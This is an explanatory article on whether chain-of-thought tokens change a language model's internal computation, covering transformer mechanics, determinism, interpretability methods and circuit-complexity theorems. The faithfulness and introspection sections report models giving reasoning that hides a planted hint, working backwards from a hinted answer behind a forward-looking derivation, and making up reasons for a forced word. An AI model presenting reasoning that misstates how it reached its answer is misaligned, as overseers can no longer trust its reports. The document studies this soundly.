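# Whether chain-of-thought tokens change a model's internal computation or only its token sequence

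## How a language model writes out its steps

A large language model is a program that takes a text and scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chat systems such as ChatGPT build a reply by running such a program repeatedly, one token per run. Many of these models answer multi-step questions far better if they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought (CoT) and the tokens in them reasoning tokens. It is less settled why the steps help. They may help only because they become part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, or the model may also compute differently inside when it writes them.

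### From a question to a token

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In the example, the model incorrectly answers 27 when it responds directly, but reaches the correct answer, 9, when it writes out the subtraction and addition first.

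Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of layers. The numbers that define each layer, called weights, come from training and stay fixed while the model answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of its open models, lists 32 layers for the version with 8 billion weights.

A tokeniser first cuts the apple question into tokens from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Llama 3). Short common words usually make one token each, while rarer words are split into several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama 3.1. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 is a list of 4,096 numbers. At this stage the vector for "20" is the same whether the 20 counts apples or years.

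The layers change that. Each one updates the vector at every token position, and the vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out some rescaling, the update has two parts:

$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

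The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Attention, the first part, is the only place where information moves between positions. For each position the layer computes three shorter vectors from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at position $i$ and all earlier positions, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

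$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\big)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The layer then sums the values $v_j$, weighted by these proportions, and a final matrix maps the result to the size of the hidden state. Each layer does this several times in parallel, with different learned weights. The hidden state at "20" can therefore include the information that the number refers to apples, if an earlier position supplies it, and the hidden state at the end of the question can include information from all three numbers.

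In these formulas, each position can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. Layer $l$ takes only the output of layer $l-1$ as input, so a result that first appears at layer 20 cannot reach layer 5 at any position during the same run.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run from the input tokens to these scores is called a forward pass. The model computes such scores at every position, as Lincroft and colleagues note, but only the scores at the last position are used to pick the next token. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and a separate selection rule picks a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. Other rules draw at random, often from a shortlist such as the 50 most probable tokens, or the smallest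 set whose probabilities add up to 95%. Apart from rounding effects in the hardware, this selection is the only step that can involve chance.

### The loop, and what the cache stores

The chosen token joins the end of the input, and the model runs again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the token sequence so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model together with its selection rule, and $\oplus$ means "append". The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

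Suppose the model has written "23 − 20 =" and then selects "3". That token becomes part of the input and goes through the same lookup table as every other token, so its starting vector is the same as if a person had typed the 3. All 32 layers then run at the new position, with the intermediate result present from layer 1 on. The model still has to add 6 to 3, which is easier than the original problem.

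Later forward passes work from the token history, and the text on the screen is only a rendering of it. Boman (2026) makes this point in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* as a correction to the common picture of CoT as a scratchpad. The difference is small in the apples example, but it matters for experiments, because a researcher who wants to change what the model has "written" has to change the token history, and can use any tokens to do so.

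The hidden states at earlier positions never change, because they depend only on tokens at or before their own position. Running the whole sequence through the model again for every new token would therefore repeat a lot of work. In practice, the software processes the question once, with all positions in parallel, and stores the keys and values from every layer in the KV cache. Each later step computes only the new position, compares its query with the stored keys, and adds its own key and value to the cache.

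Attention at each new position draws on cached keys and values from earlier tokens. These hold much more than the identity of those tokens, so in one sense the model does carry a private memory alongside the written text. But the cache is a saved copy of something the model could recompute. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that fixed formulas give the keys and values from the hidden states. They also removed the cache from six small models (135 million to 4 billion weights), generated 30 tokens with greedy decoding, and got the same tokens as with the cache.

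*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared three models' outputs on arithmetic problems with and without the cache, for up to 128 tokens. The outputs diverged every time, even under greedy decoding, because of rounding. The hardware adds numbers in a different order with and without a cache, and in 16-bit arithmetic the order slightly changes the sum. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this small difference changes which one the model picks, and the texts differ from there. The divergence disappeared when Chodavarapu and Xu switched to 32-bit arithmetic. So the two papers agree on the mathematics. The divergence is a reason to hold numerical settings fixed when comparing runs, but it is not evidence that the cache holds extra information.

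### Getting a model to write steps

The generation loop does not require the model to work in steps. If the most probable token after the question is a number, the model gives its answer after one forward pass or very few. Wei and colleagues made written steps more probable by putting eight solved problems, each with its steps written out, before the question. Large models then continued in the same style. On GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to figures in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022).

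Kojima and colleagues then found that the solved examples were not necessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then added a second prompt asking for the final answer. This raised the GSM8K accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 10.4% to 40.7%, but gave no gain on two sets of commonsense questions. The difference between types of task seems to have held up. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which CoT prompts helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and much less elsewhere.

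*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) reports a more recent test of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily earnings ($18). The direct prompt was "Answer only with the final numeric result. Do not show steps." The CoT prompt told the model to reason step by step and finish with the answer in a fixed format. The model got 8.7% of the problems right with the direct prompt and 84.6% with the CoT prompt.

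Some of that gap reflects the choice of test. Mehrafarin and colleagues chose GSM8K because CoT helps a great deal there, and chose models that reliably obey an instruction to skip the steps, so the gap is close to the top of the range. Still, both conditions used the same weights, questions and greedy selection rule. In 2022 Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of around 100 billion weights, and below 10 billion the written steps mostly made answers worse. An 8-billion-weight model now gains 76 percentage points, so the threshold must have been specific to the models of that time and how developers trained them, rather than a general limit on transformers of a given size.

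Many newer models write out steps without being told to. Developers train them to produce reasoning tokens before answering any question; OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) are well-known early examples. Often the training scores only the final answer. Levy and colleagues observe that the reasoning tokens are then constrained only to lead to good answers, and need not describe the computation that produced them. This training changes the model's weights, which a prompt cannot do. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one therefore mixes the effect of different weights with the effect of the reasoning tokens, while comparing two prompts on the same model keeps the weights fixed. Both kinds of model use the same generation loop, which treats reasoning tokens and answer tokens alike.

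### Looking at hidden states

To find out whether chain-of-thought tokens change a model's internal computation, researchers have to examine its hidden states. A hidden state may be a list of 4,096 numbers, which people can't interpret just by reading, so researchers use a handful of methods to analyze it.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. For example, a probe could use the state at the end of the apple question to predict whether the correct answer is above 5. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the most common type, a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and turns it into a probability. If the probe succeeds on problems outside its training set, the state contains the information in an easily extracted form.

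The logit lens, which needs no training, takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the conversion into token scores that the model normally uses only after its last layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the method to a writer called nostalgebraist, in 2020. If "3" ranks high at layer 20 before the model has written any 3, that suggests the model has already done the subtraction. The readings are approximate. A token that leads at one layer may no longer rank high at the next, and a state can hold information that later layers depend on even when no matching token ranks high.

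A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), presents it as dictionary learning for finding features. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as subtraction or a number being a price, so that they can list the features active at a given token. People or other models label the directions by looking at examples, and the labels can be wrong.

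All three methods leave the model's computation unchanged, which limits what they can show. Pan and colleagues write that correlational analysis "only proves information presence". For example, a probe could probably tell from the hidden states that the starting number of apples, 23, is odd, but this wouldn't show that the model uses that fact to find the answer. The information may be only a by-product of representing the number.

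To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Activation patching does this by copying a hidden state from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome" and one about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". A researcher then replaces one hidden state in the Colosseum run with the state from the same layer in the Eiffel Tower run. If the output becomes "Paris", that state was sufficient to change the answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else or had another route to the output. Mehrafarin and colleagues use the same method to move hidden states from a run with written steps into a run without them.

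Steering is also an intervention, but it uses a direction instead of a complete state. The researcher adds the direction to the hidden states, or removes it, while the model runs. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for reading and editing hidden states, lists steering alongside patching. If adding a direction makes a model start writing out steps under a direct prompt, the direction can cause that behaviour. This does not establish that a CoT prompt normally works through the same direction. A better test of that would be to remove the direction under a CoT prompt and check whether the steps or the gain disappear.

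Pan and colleagues write that CoT prompting "fundamentally changes the model's internal computation" and puts the model into a "reasoning mode". A plainer description is that the same weights run repeatedly on an input that grows by one token each time. Both descriptions could fit the jump from 8.7% to 84.6%, which leaves open whether a model that writes out its steps does anything internally that the longer input does not already account for.

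## What the hypothesis says and which readings are true by construction

In its short form, the hypothesis is that chain of thought changes the tokens and not the computation. That can mean several things, and some of them are true or false before anyone runs an experiment. Take the cafeteria problem again, just before the model gives its answer. After a CoT prompt, the input consists of the question, the instruction and a written step such as "23 − 20 = 3". After a direct prompt, it consists of the question and an instruction to give only the answer. The hypothesis could then mean that:

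- (a) the weights are the same in both runs;
- (b) the hidden states at later positions, including the one from which the model predicts the answer, are the same in both runs;
- (c) the instruction to reason step by step puts the model in no different internal state before it writes the first step;
- (d) the answer depends only on which tokens the model wrote, and not on what the layers computed at the positions of those tokens.

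Reading (a) is trivially true if both prompts go to the same model, because generating tokens doesn't change the weights. It is also uninformative, because the same weights can perform different computations, just as a pocket calculator has the same circuits when it adds and when it multiplies.

Reading (b) is false, and the attention formula comes close to showing this by itself. The state at the last position includes a weighted sum of values from earlier positions, so adding "23 − 20 = 3" changes what goes into the sum. Someone could still suspect that the differences cancel out higher up. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost never do. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, consider the squared distance between their final hidden states at the last position, as a function of the weights $\theta$:

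$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts, such as weights that make one attention head focus on the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that this remains true after training by gradient descent. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same final state.

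The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and heavy rounding could in principle make two states coincide. It also proves only that the states differ, possibly by a tiny and useless amount, but that is enough to reject (b).

The literal form of (c) is also false. "Let's think step by step" and "give only the answer" are different tokens, so the hidden states after them differ before the model has written anything. This difference may only make step-like tokens probable, or it may do more, such as change how the model handles the subtraction itself. No theorem about transformers settles this, so (c) is an empirical claim when read less literally. Claim (d) is also empirical, but it is easy to confuse with something that follows from the design.

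### The determinism argument

What follows from the design is that the tokens fix everything else. The argument has four premises:

1. The weights do not change while the model answers.
2. The hardware does the same arithmetic in the same order every time.
3. The token sequence is the only input to a forward pass.
4. The hidden state at a position depends only on that position and earlier ones.

Now go up through the layers. Before layer 1, the vector at position $i$ comes from a lookup of token $t_i$. Layer 1 combines the vectors from positions 1 to $i$, so its output depends on the tokens $t_1$ to $t_i$ and on nothing else. Layer 2 combines the outputs of layer 1, so the same holds for layer 2, and so on to the top:

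$$h_i^{(l)} = F_i^{(l)}(t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

where $F_i^{(l)}$ is a fixed function. Keys and values come from the hidden states by fixed formulas, so the entire KV cache is also a function of the tokens. If $x$ is the token sequence so far and $C(x)$ is the cache, then

$$P(\text{next token} \mid x, C(x)) = P(\text{next token} \mid x)$$

This is why the generation loop, as Levy and colleagues write it, needs no separate term for memory. They count the random seed as part of each call to the model. Without a fixed seed, the preceding tokens determine the probabilities of the next token but not which token is sampled. Once a token is in the sequence, its effect on later computation is the same whether it was the most likely choice or an improbable one.

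The blog post *information flow in transformers*, by nostalgebraist, makes the same point by looking at how developers train these models. A transformer generates text one token at a time, but in training it processes all positions of a finished text, which it did not write, in parallel. The design guarantees that both modes compute the same thing, since training would otherwise prepare the model poorly for generation.

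The second premise, about arithmetic, fails most often in practice. Chodavarapu and Xu's cached and uncached runs diverged in 16-bit arithmetic. They tried to undo the divergence by copying hidden states from one run into the other, but the median recovery was under 1% because the rounding differences were already in the stored keys and values. So in 16-bit arithmetic, the only thing the cache holds beyond the tokens is rounding error.

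Commercial services add another source of variation. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explaining that a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and that identical prompts give different outputs because the batch size varies with the load. Software can remove this effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fully deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, with a slowdown of about 34%. Researchers can therefore meet the premise about arithmetic, though hardly through an ordinary public interface.

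The third premise, that tokens are the only input, holds for standard transformers but not for every system described as reasoning step by step. In *HybridThinker* (2026), the model writes a step and then runs a forward pass over special memory tokens, whose keys and values serve as a compressed summary of the step. The software later deletes the cached step and keeps the summary. Someone with a full log that included the deleted tokens could rebuild the summary, but the tokens still in the context are not enough. The system in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) compresses each written thought into a fixed-size set of vectors, adds them to the input at an early layer, and never puts the thought's tokens into the main model's context.

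### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues build on this argument a general account of reasoning tokens called State over Tokens. As in computer science, "state" means the information a process needs in order to continue. They illustrate the idea with a person in a room who has a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, but not every calculation behind them, and might well use private abbreviations. A visitor who read the board afterwards could easily misunderstand it.

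Their second example has no person in it. The Catalan numbers are a sequence that comes up in counting problems, with $C_0 = 1$ and

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i \, C_{n-1-i}$$

A simple function can compute the Catalan numbers in order, using the earlier numbers to calculate the next one and appending it to the list. To find the sixth number, it produces 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. The last step needs all the earlier ones: $1 \cdot 14 + 1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 + 14 \cdot 1 = 42$. Few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how the function got 42, because the list contains only results and not the multiplication and addition that produced them.

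Levy and colleagues then vary the function in two ways. One variant computes two numbers per call and appends only the second, so it writes 1, 5, 42 and skips half the intermediate results. The other adds 10 to every number before appending it and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Its list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it subtracts 10 from the last entry to report 42. This second variant works as well as the original, but anyone who assumed its list showed the actual intermediate results would be wrong about every entry.

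The example proves that tokens can carry a computation without describing it, but it gives no reason to think that language models write in a shifted code. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of ordinary language may push models to use words roughly as people do, since a private code would go against that training.

The whiteboard analogy is also misleading in one respect, because the person who returns to the room sees only words, while a transformer also has the hidden states it computed at every earlier position.

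### Pasted and generated steps

Suppose a model generates "23 − 20 = 3", and a researcher then pastes the same tokens after the same question and instruction in a new run. If the four premises hold, all hidden states and next-token probabilities are the same in both runs. A pasted chain of thought therefore has the same effect as a generated one, provided the whole prefix is identical.

Copying a model's reasoning steps into a new context can break that condition in several ways. If a researcher takes steps written under a CoT prompt and pastes them after a direct prompt, the instruction is different. If the steps go into the user's message instead of the model's reply, the tokens that mark whose turn it is are different. Even an exact copy of the text may contain different tokens, because a model can generate a word in different pieces from those the tokeniser would split it into.

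Some models can tell when their own reply contains text they did not write. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied this using prefills, which are passages that a researcher inserts into the model's reply. Frontier models sometimes said they had not written these passages. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether they flagged the passage as foreign, while a mismatch with their usual preferences mainly affected whether they returned to the answer they would otherwise have given. Hidden formatting artifacts also had an effect. These findings are consistent with the argument above because each cue is a property of the token sequence. A passage that matched the model's own output token for token, in the same context, would contain no such cue.

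### The objection from richer hidden states

A better objection to calling the tokens the sole carrier of state is that later positions attend to keys and values, which are computed from hidden states that can hold much more information than a token. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a token carries at most about 17 bits, while a single hidden state, stored at 16 bits per number, can hold up to 65,536 bits.

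In the cafeteria problem, the layers at the position of the written "3" could add it to the 6 apples from the question. The hidden state there would then encode 9, which a later position could use directly. The answer would come from the computation at the position of the "3", since the token itself supplies only the 3.

The design restricts this route because a result cannot pass from a higher layer to a lower one. In an example from nostalgebraist, if a result appears 80% of the way up the stack, later positions can use it only in the last fifth of the layers. Writing "3" as a token removes that limit, so it can help even if the hidden states already contained the 3.

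An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that later output can depend on earlier hidden states even when the tokens stay the same. The experimenters gave Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, they asked whether the model had meant to say that. Normally it apologised and called the word an accident. The experimenters then repeated the test with the same text, but added a direction representing "bread" to the hidden states at the positions of the original sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

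The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentence and word. As a control, it also tested adding the direction for an unrelated word, to check that the match with the forced word mattered and not just the disturbance. Adding the matching direction after the forced reply did not have a similar effect. Every token up to the model's answer was the same with and without the added direction, so the change in the answer must have come through the hidden states.

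This result is consistent with the determinism argument, because the experimenters deliberately broke the third premise by feeding in something other than tokens. The effect would have disappeared if the software had discarded the altered states and recomputed them from the text. The result does refute the inference from "the tokens fix the answer" to "only the identity of the tokens matters". The first statement is true by construction, but the second, which is reading (d), could be false even in a perfectly deterministic model, since the tokens may fix the answer through a great deal of computation at their own positions. The experiment altered states in the question rather than in a chain of thought, and it did not involve solving problems, so it shows that the route exists but not how much of the benefit of written steps depends on it.

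Watching ordinary runs will not settle this either, because the tokens and hidden states always vary together in an undisturbed model. The tokens determine the hidden states, and by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the hidden states almost surely identify the tokens. To separate them, a researcher has to change one without the usual change in the other, for example by altering the hidden states while keeping the tokens fixed, or by replacing the written steps with tokens that contain no information about the question.

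### Who holds what

Levy and colleagues hold that only the token sequence persists from one forward pass to the next. On their account, most of the computation inside each pass never appears in the text, but they do not claim it is unimportant. They treat how a model encodes and decodes its state as a research question. This commits them to the determinism argument but not to the strong form of (d).

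Boman's position is close to theirs. Boman describes CoT as feedback, in which each selected token returns to the input and shapes the next forward pass. The first version of Boman's paper described CoT as a scratchpad and said that the model could attend to the reasoning on its output tape. But the formal rules in that version already had the forward pass work from a separate tape of tokens, and a later correction made the prose match them. Levy and colleagues have a different objection to the word "scratchpad", which is that people use one to supplement their memory, whereas a model has no other memory between passes.

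Pan and colleagues appear to disagree with both when they speak of a "reasoning mode", but their evidence shows only how a model uses written steps once they are there, as anyone who rejects (b) would expect. One finding is the iteration head, an attention head that focuses on earlier output in order to continue from it, for example on "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". The head is part of the weights under both a CoT prompt and a direct prompt, and it has nothing to focus on until "Step 4" is in the input. Another finding is a set of neurons in a Llama 2 model that hold partial results in arithmetic, such as a carried digit. Neither finding compares the model's internal state under the two prompts before the first step, which a claim about a "mode" would require.

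A third result in the survey challenges the token-only view more. On tasks where a model has to keep track of a changing situation, researchers found groups of neurons that corresponded to the current state of the problem and continued to work when some of the written steps were wrong or missing. If this is right, the hidden states contained something that the tokens did not spell out, which counts against (d) but has no bearing on (c).

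The survey's summary is that models use generated tokens as external memory for stepwise internal computation. Levy and colleagues could accept nearly all of that. The two papers differ mainly over whether to call what happens inside the model a change in the computation. The answer depends on which of the four readings is meant.

### Causal dependence and faithfulness

Two further claims are easily confused. One is that the answer depends causally on the reasoning tokens, so changing them changes the answer. The other is that the text is faithful, meaning that it correctly explains how the model reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a demanding version of the second claim, in which a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the result.

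Barez and colleagues also use the phrase "causal dependence" for one of their four criteria for faithfulness, but in a different sense. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt falsely hints that these add up to 32. The model may copy "32" into its last step and give that as its answer without mentioning the hint. They count this as a failure of causal dependence because the hint was the real reason for the answer. But the answer may still depend on the written "32" in the plain sense that editing it would change the answer.

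The same goes for a case they cite in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of its internal states found that it had worked backwards, producing 0.8 because that value would give 4. The text is not faithful because it presents the steps in the reverse of the order that led the model to 0.8. Whether later tokens still used the written 0.8 is a separate question.

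Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, 2025) found cases of each property without the other. They planted cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option X, and kept the cases where the cue changed the model's answer. They then gave the model its written steps again one at a time, asked for an answer after each, and recorded the probability of its original final answer.

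In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, that probability often rose over the course of a chain of thought that never mentioned the cue, so the steps moved the model towards its answer but left out the reason for it. In QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model tested on a set of difficult science questions, the chain of thought explicitly described relying on the cue. But the probability was already high before the first step and stayed roughly flat, so the steps made little difference to the answer. The test covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, the failure to mention a planted cue, and a rising probability is weaker evidence that the answer depends on the steps than editing the steps would provide. The results are still enough to show that mentioning the cue and influencing the answer are separate properties of a chain of thought, and that measuring one is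 no substitute for measuring the other.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports a small measurement that supports the same conclusion. It scored chains of thought from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, on easy science questions. Each chain was scored for concept alignment, using a sparse autoencoder, and for causal effect. Of the chains with above-median alignment, 52% also had an above-median effect, compared with 48% of the rest, a correlation of 0.04. In one chain, the model correctly wrote that people learn skills through experience and that genes determine height. Both facts support option B, but the model answered D.

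## What written tokens add to computation in theory

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, which limits how many calculations can build on one another before the model writes anything. Serial depth is the largest number of computing steps that must follow one another between input and answer. It does not increase with the length of the input, but it does increase when the model writes a token and reads it back in.

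### The depth argument

Count the work of one layer at one position as one step, and let $D$ be the length of the longest path of steps that leads to a hidden state. Vectors fresh from the lookup table have $D = 0$. The state at position $i$ and layer $l$ can use only states from layer $l-1$, at position $i$ or earlier. If the whole input is there from the start, this gives

$$D\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = 1 + \max_{j \le i} D\big(h_j^{(l-1)}\big) = l$$

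The result does not depend on position. A path can jump forward a thousand positions or stay where it is, but every step moves up exactly one layer, so the path ends after $L$ layers. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, a path has at most 32 steps. Adding a thousand filler tokens, such as dots, after the question would let each layer compute at a thousand more positions in parallel, but the longest path would still have 32 steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper.

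A token that the model selects is different, because its identity is the outcome of a complete forward pass. When the token goes back through the lookup table, its starting vector inherits that depth, so $D(h_{i+1}^{(0)}) = D(h_i^{(L)})$. The first reasoning token can therefore come at the end of a path of $L$ steps, the second at the end of $2L$, and an answer after $k$ reasoning tokens at the end of

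$$D_{\text{answer}} \le (k+1)L$$

With 100 reasoning tokens, Llama 3 could reach 3,232 steps instead of 32. Ordinary text probably stays far below this limit. In "23 − 20 = 3", for example, the 23 is only copied from the question. A token that the model would write regardless of the question adds nothing to the path. So $k$ counts only tokens whose identity depends on earlier results.

Once a model has written $k$ tokens, a fresh copy given the finished text can recompute every hidden state, and the whole KV cache, in a single parallel pass of $L$ layers, because the tokens fix all the hidden states. Anything in the original computation that took more than $L$ consecutive layers must therefore have passed through the identities of the tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits ($\log_2 128{,}000$), so $k$ tokens carry at most $17k$ bits. One token is enough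 for an intermediate result such as 3, but a half-finished table of 20 numbers would need many.

Hidden states can still carry the results of shorter calculations to later positions, so this limit does not settle whether the answer depends only on which tokens the model wrote, which is reading (d).

### Tracking a ball under cups

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in place 1. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 2, and finally 4 and 5. The ball moves to place 3, stays there, moves to 5, stays there, and ends in place 4.

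A model that writes the ball's place after every swap produces "3 3 5 5 4". To write each token, it needs only the last place it wrote and the next swap. Looking these up takes the same few layers however many swaps there are, so a model with a fixed number of layers can follow a series of any length.

Without writing intermediate tokens, a model can work out one swap per layer, but this fails after about $L$ swaps. A faster method is to merge the swaps in pairs. The first two can be merged into one rearrangement (1 goes to 3, 3 to 1, 2 to 4, 4 to 2, and 5 stays) without knowing where the ball is, while another position merges the third and fourth. The next round merges those two results, and so on, so a series of $n$ swaps takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds instead of $n$. This method uses less depth but more width, because each position has to store one of 120 possible rearrangements rather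 than one of five places.

The method is quite general. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) cites a proof that a depth of order $\log n$ is enough to simulate any finite-state automaton on $n$ input symbols. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. The ball tracker is one, with five states. If a merge took four layers (an arbitrary figure), 32 layers would allow eight rounds, enough for 256 swaps. A million swaps would take 20 rounds, or 80 layers. The limit for a model with $L$ layers can therefore be much higher than $L$ swaps, but a fixed number of layers still appears to impose one.

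Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this task in which the model combines a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five. Models that wrote out the partial results solved the task. The written steps also gave these models many more correct labels to learn from, so Li and colleagues added a third condition in which models learned to predict the same partial results but could not feed them back as input. Models in this condition did not solve the task well, so the extra labels cannot account for the whole gain.

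In a similar experiment by He and colleagues, four-layer models that wrote a running result were correct at every length tested, from 8 to 128 items. Models trained without a chain of thought did well only on short series, and adding layers raised the length at which they failed.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists state the depth limit in terms of Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is its longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain that circuits suit transformers better than older models of computation do because circuits and transformers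 both consist of a fixed number of layers that each do a lot of work in parallel.

The most important class is TC⁰. It contains the problems that a family of circuits can solve under these conditions:

- the depth is the same for every input length;
- the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$;
- the gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1), and all but NOT can take any number of inputs.

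TC⁰ includes parity (deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s) and the multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers. Without MAJORITY gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰, which does not include parity.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one forward pass, can solve only problems in TC⁰. To prove this, researchers build a small circuit for each operation in a layer, such as the weighted average in attention, and connect the circuits layer by layer. Since the number of layers is fixed, the total depth of the circuit is too. The proof applies to models that store each number with a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, which is just enough to count positions. With a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware, a model can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class. Li and colleagues conclude that such a transformer must eventually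 fail to count as its input gets longer.

The cup problem belongs to a class called NC¹, whose circuits have gates with at most two inputs and a depth of order $\log n$. It is complete for that class, meaning that simple circuits can translate any other problem in NC¹ into it. If TC⁰ contained the cup problem, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Most researchers believe they are not, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, although the gap between those two is much larger.

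### The theorems with a chain of thought

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input length $n$. The main results below apply to transformers with a fixed number of layers and a precision of order $\log n$.

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length $n$ | Problems the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Order of $\log n$ | Still at most TC⁰ |
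| Order of $n$ | Every finite-state automaton, including the cup problem; at most what a computer can do in roughly $n^2$ steps |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P |

The last two rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). The proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time, using one reasoning token per step however long the computation is. Each token records details of its step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer cannot store the tape, so it reconstructs the symbol it needs from this record. It adds up all earlier moves to find the machine's current place on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

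The construction assumes a mask that hides each position from itself, a slightly more general form of the usual rescaling between layers, and idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. The upper limits in the table hold without these assumptions.

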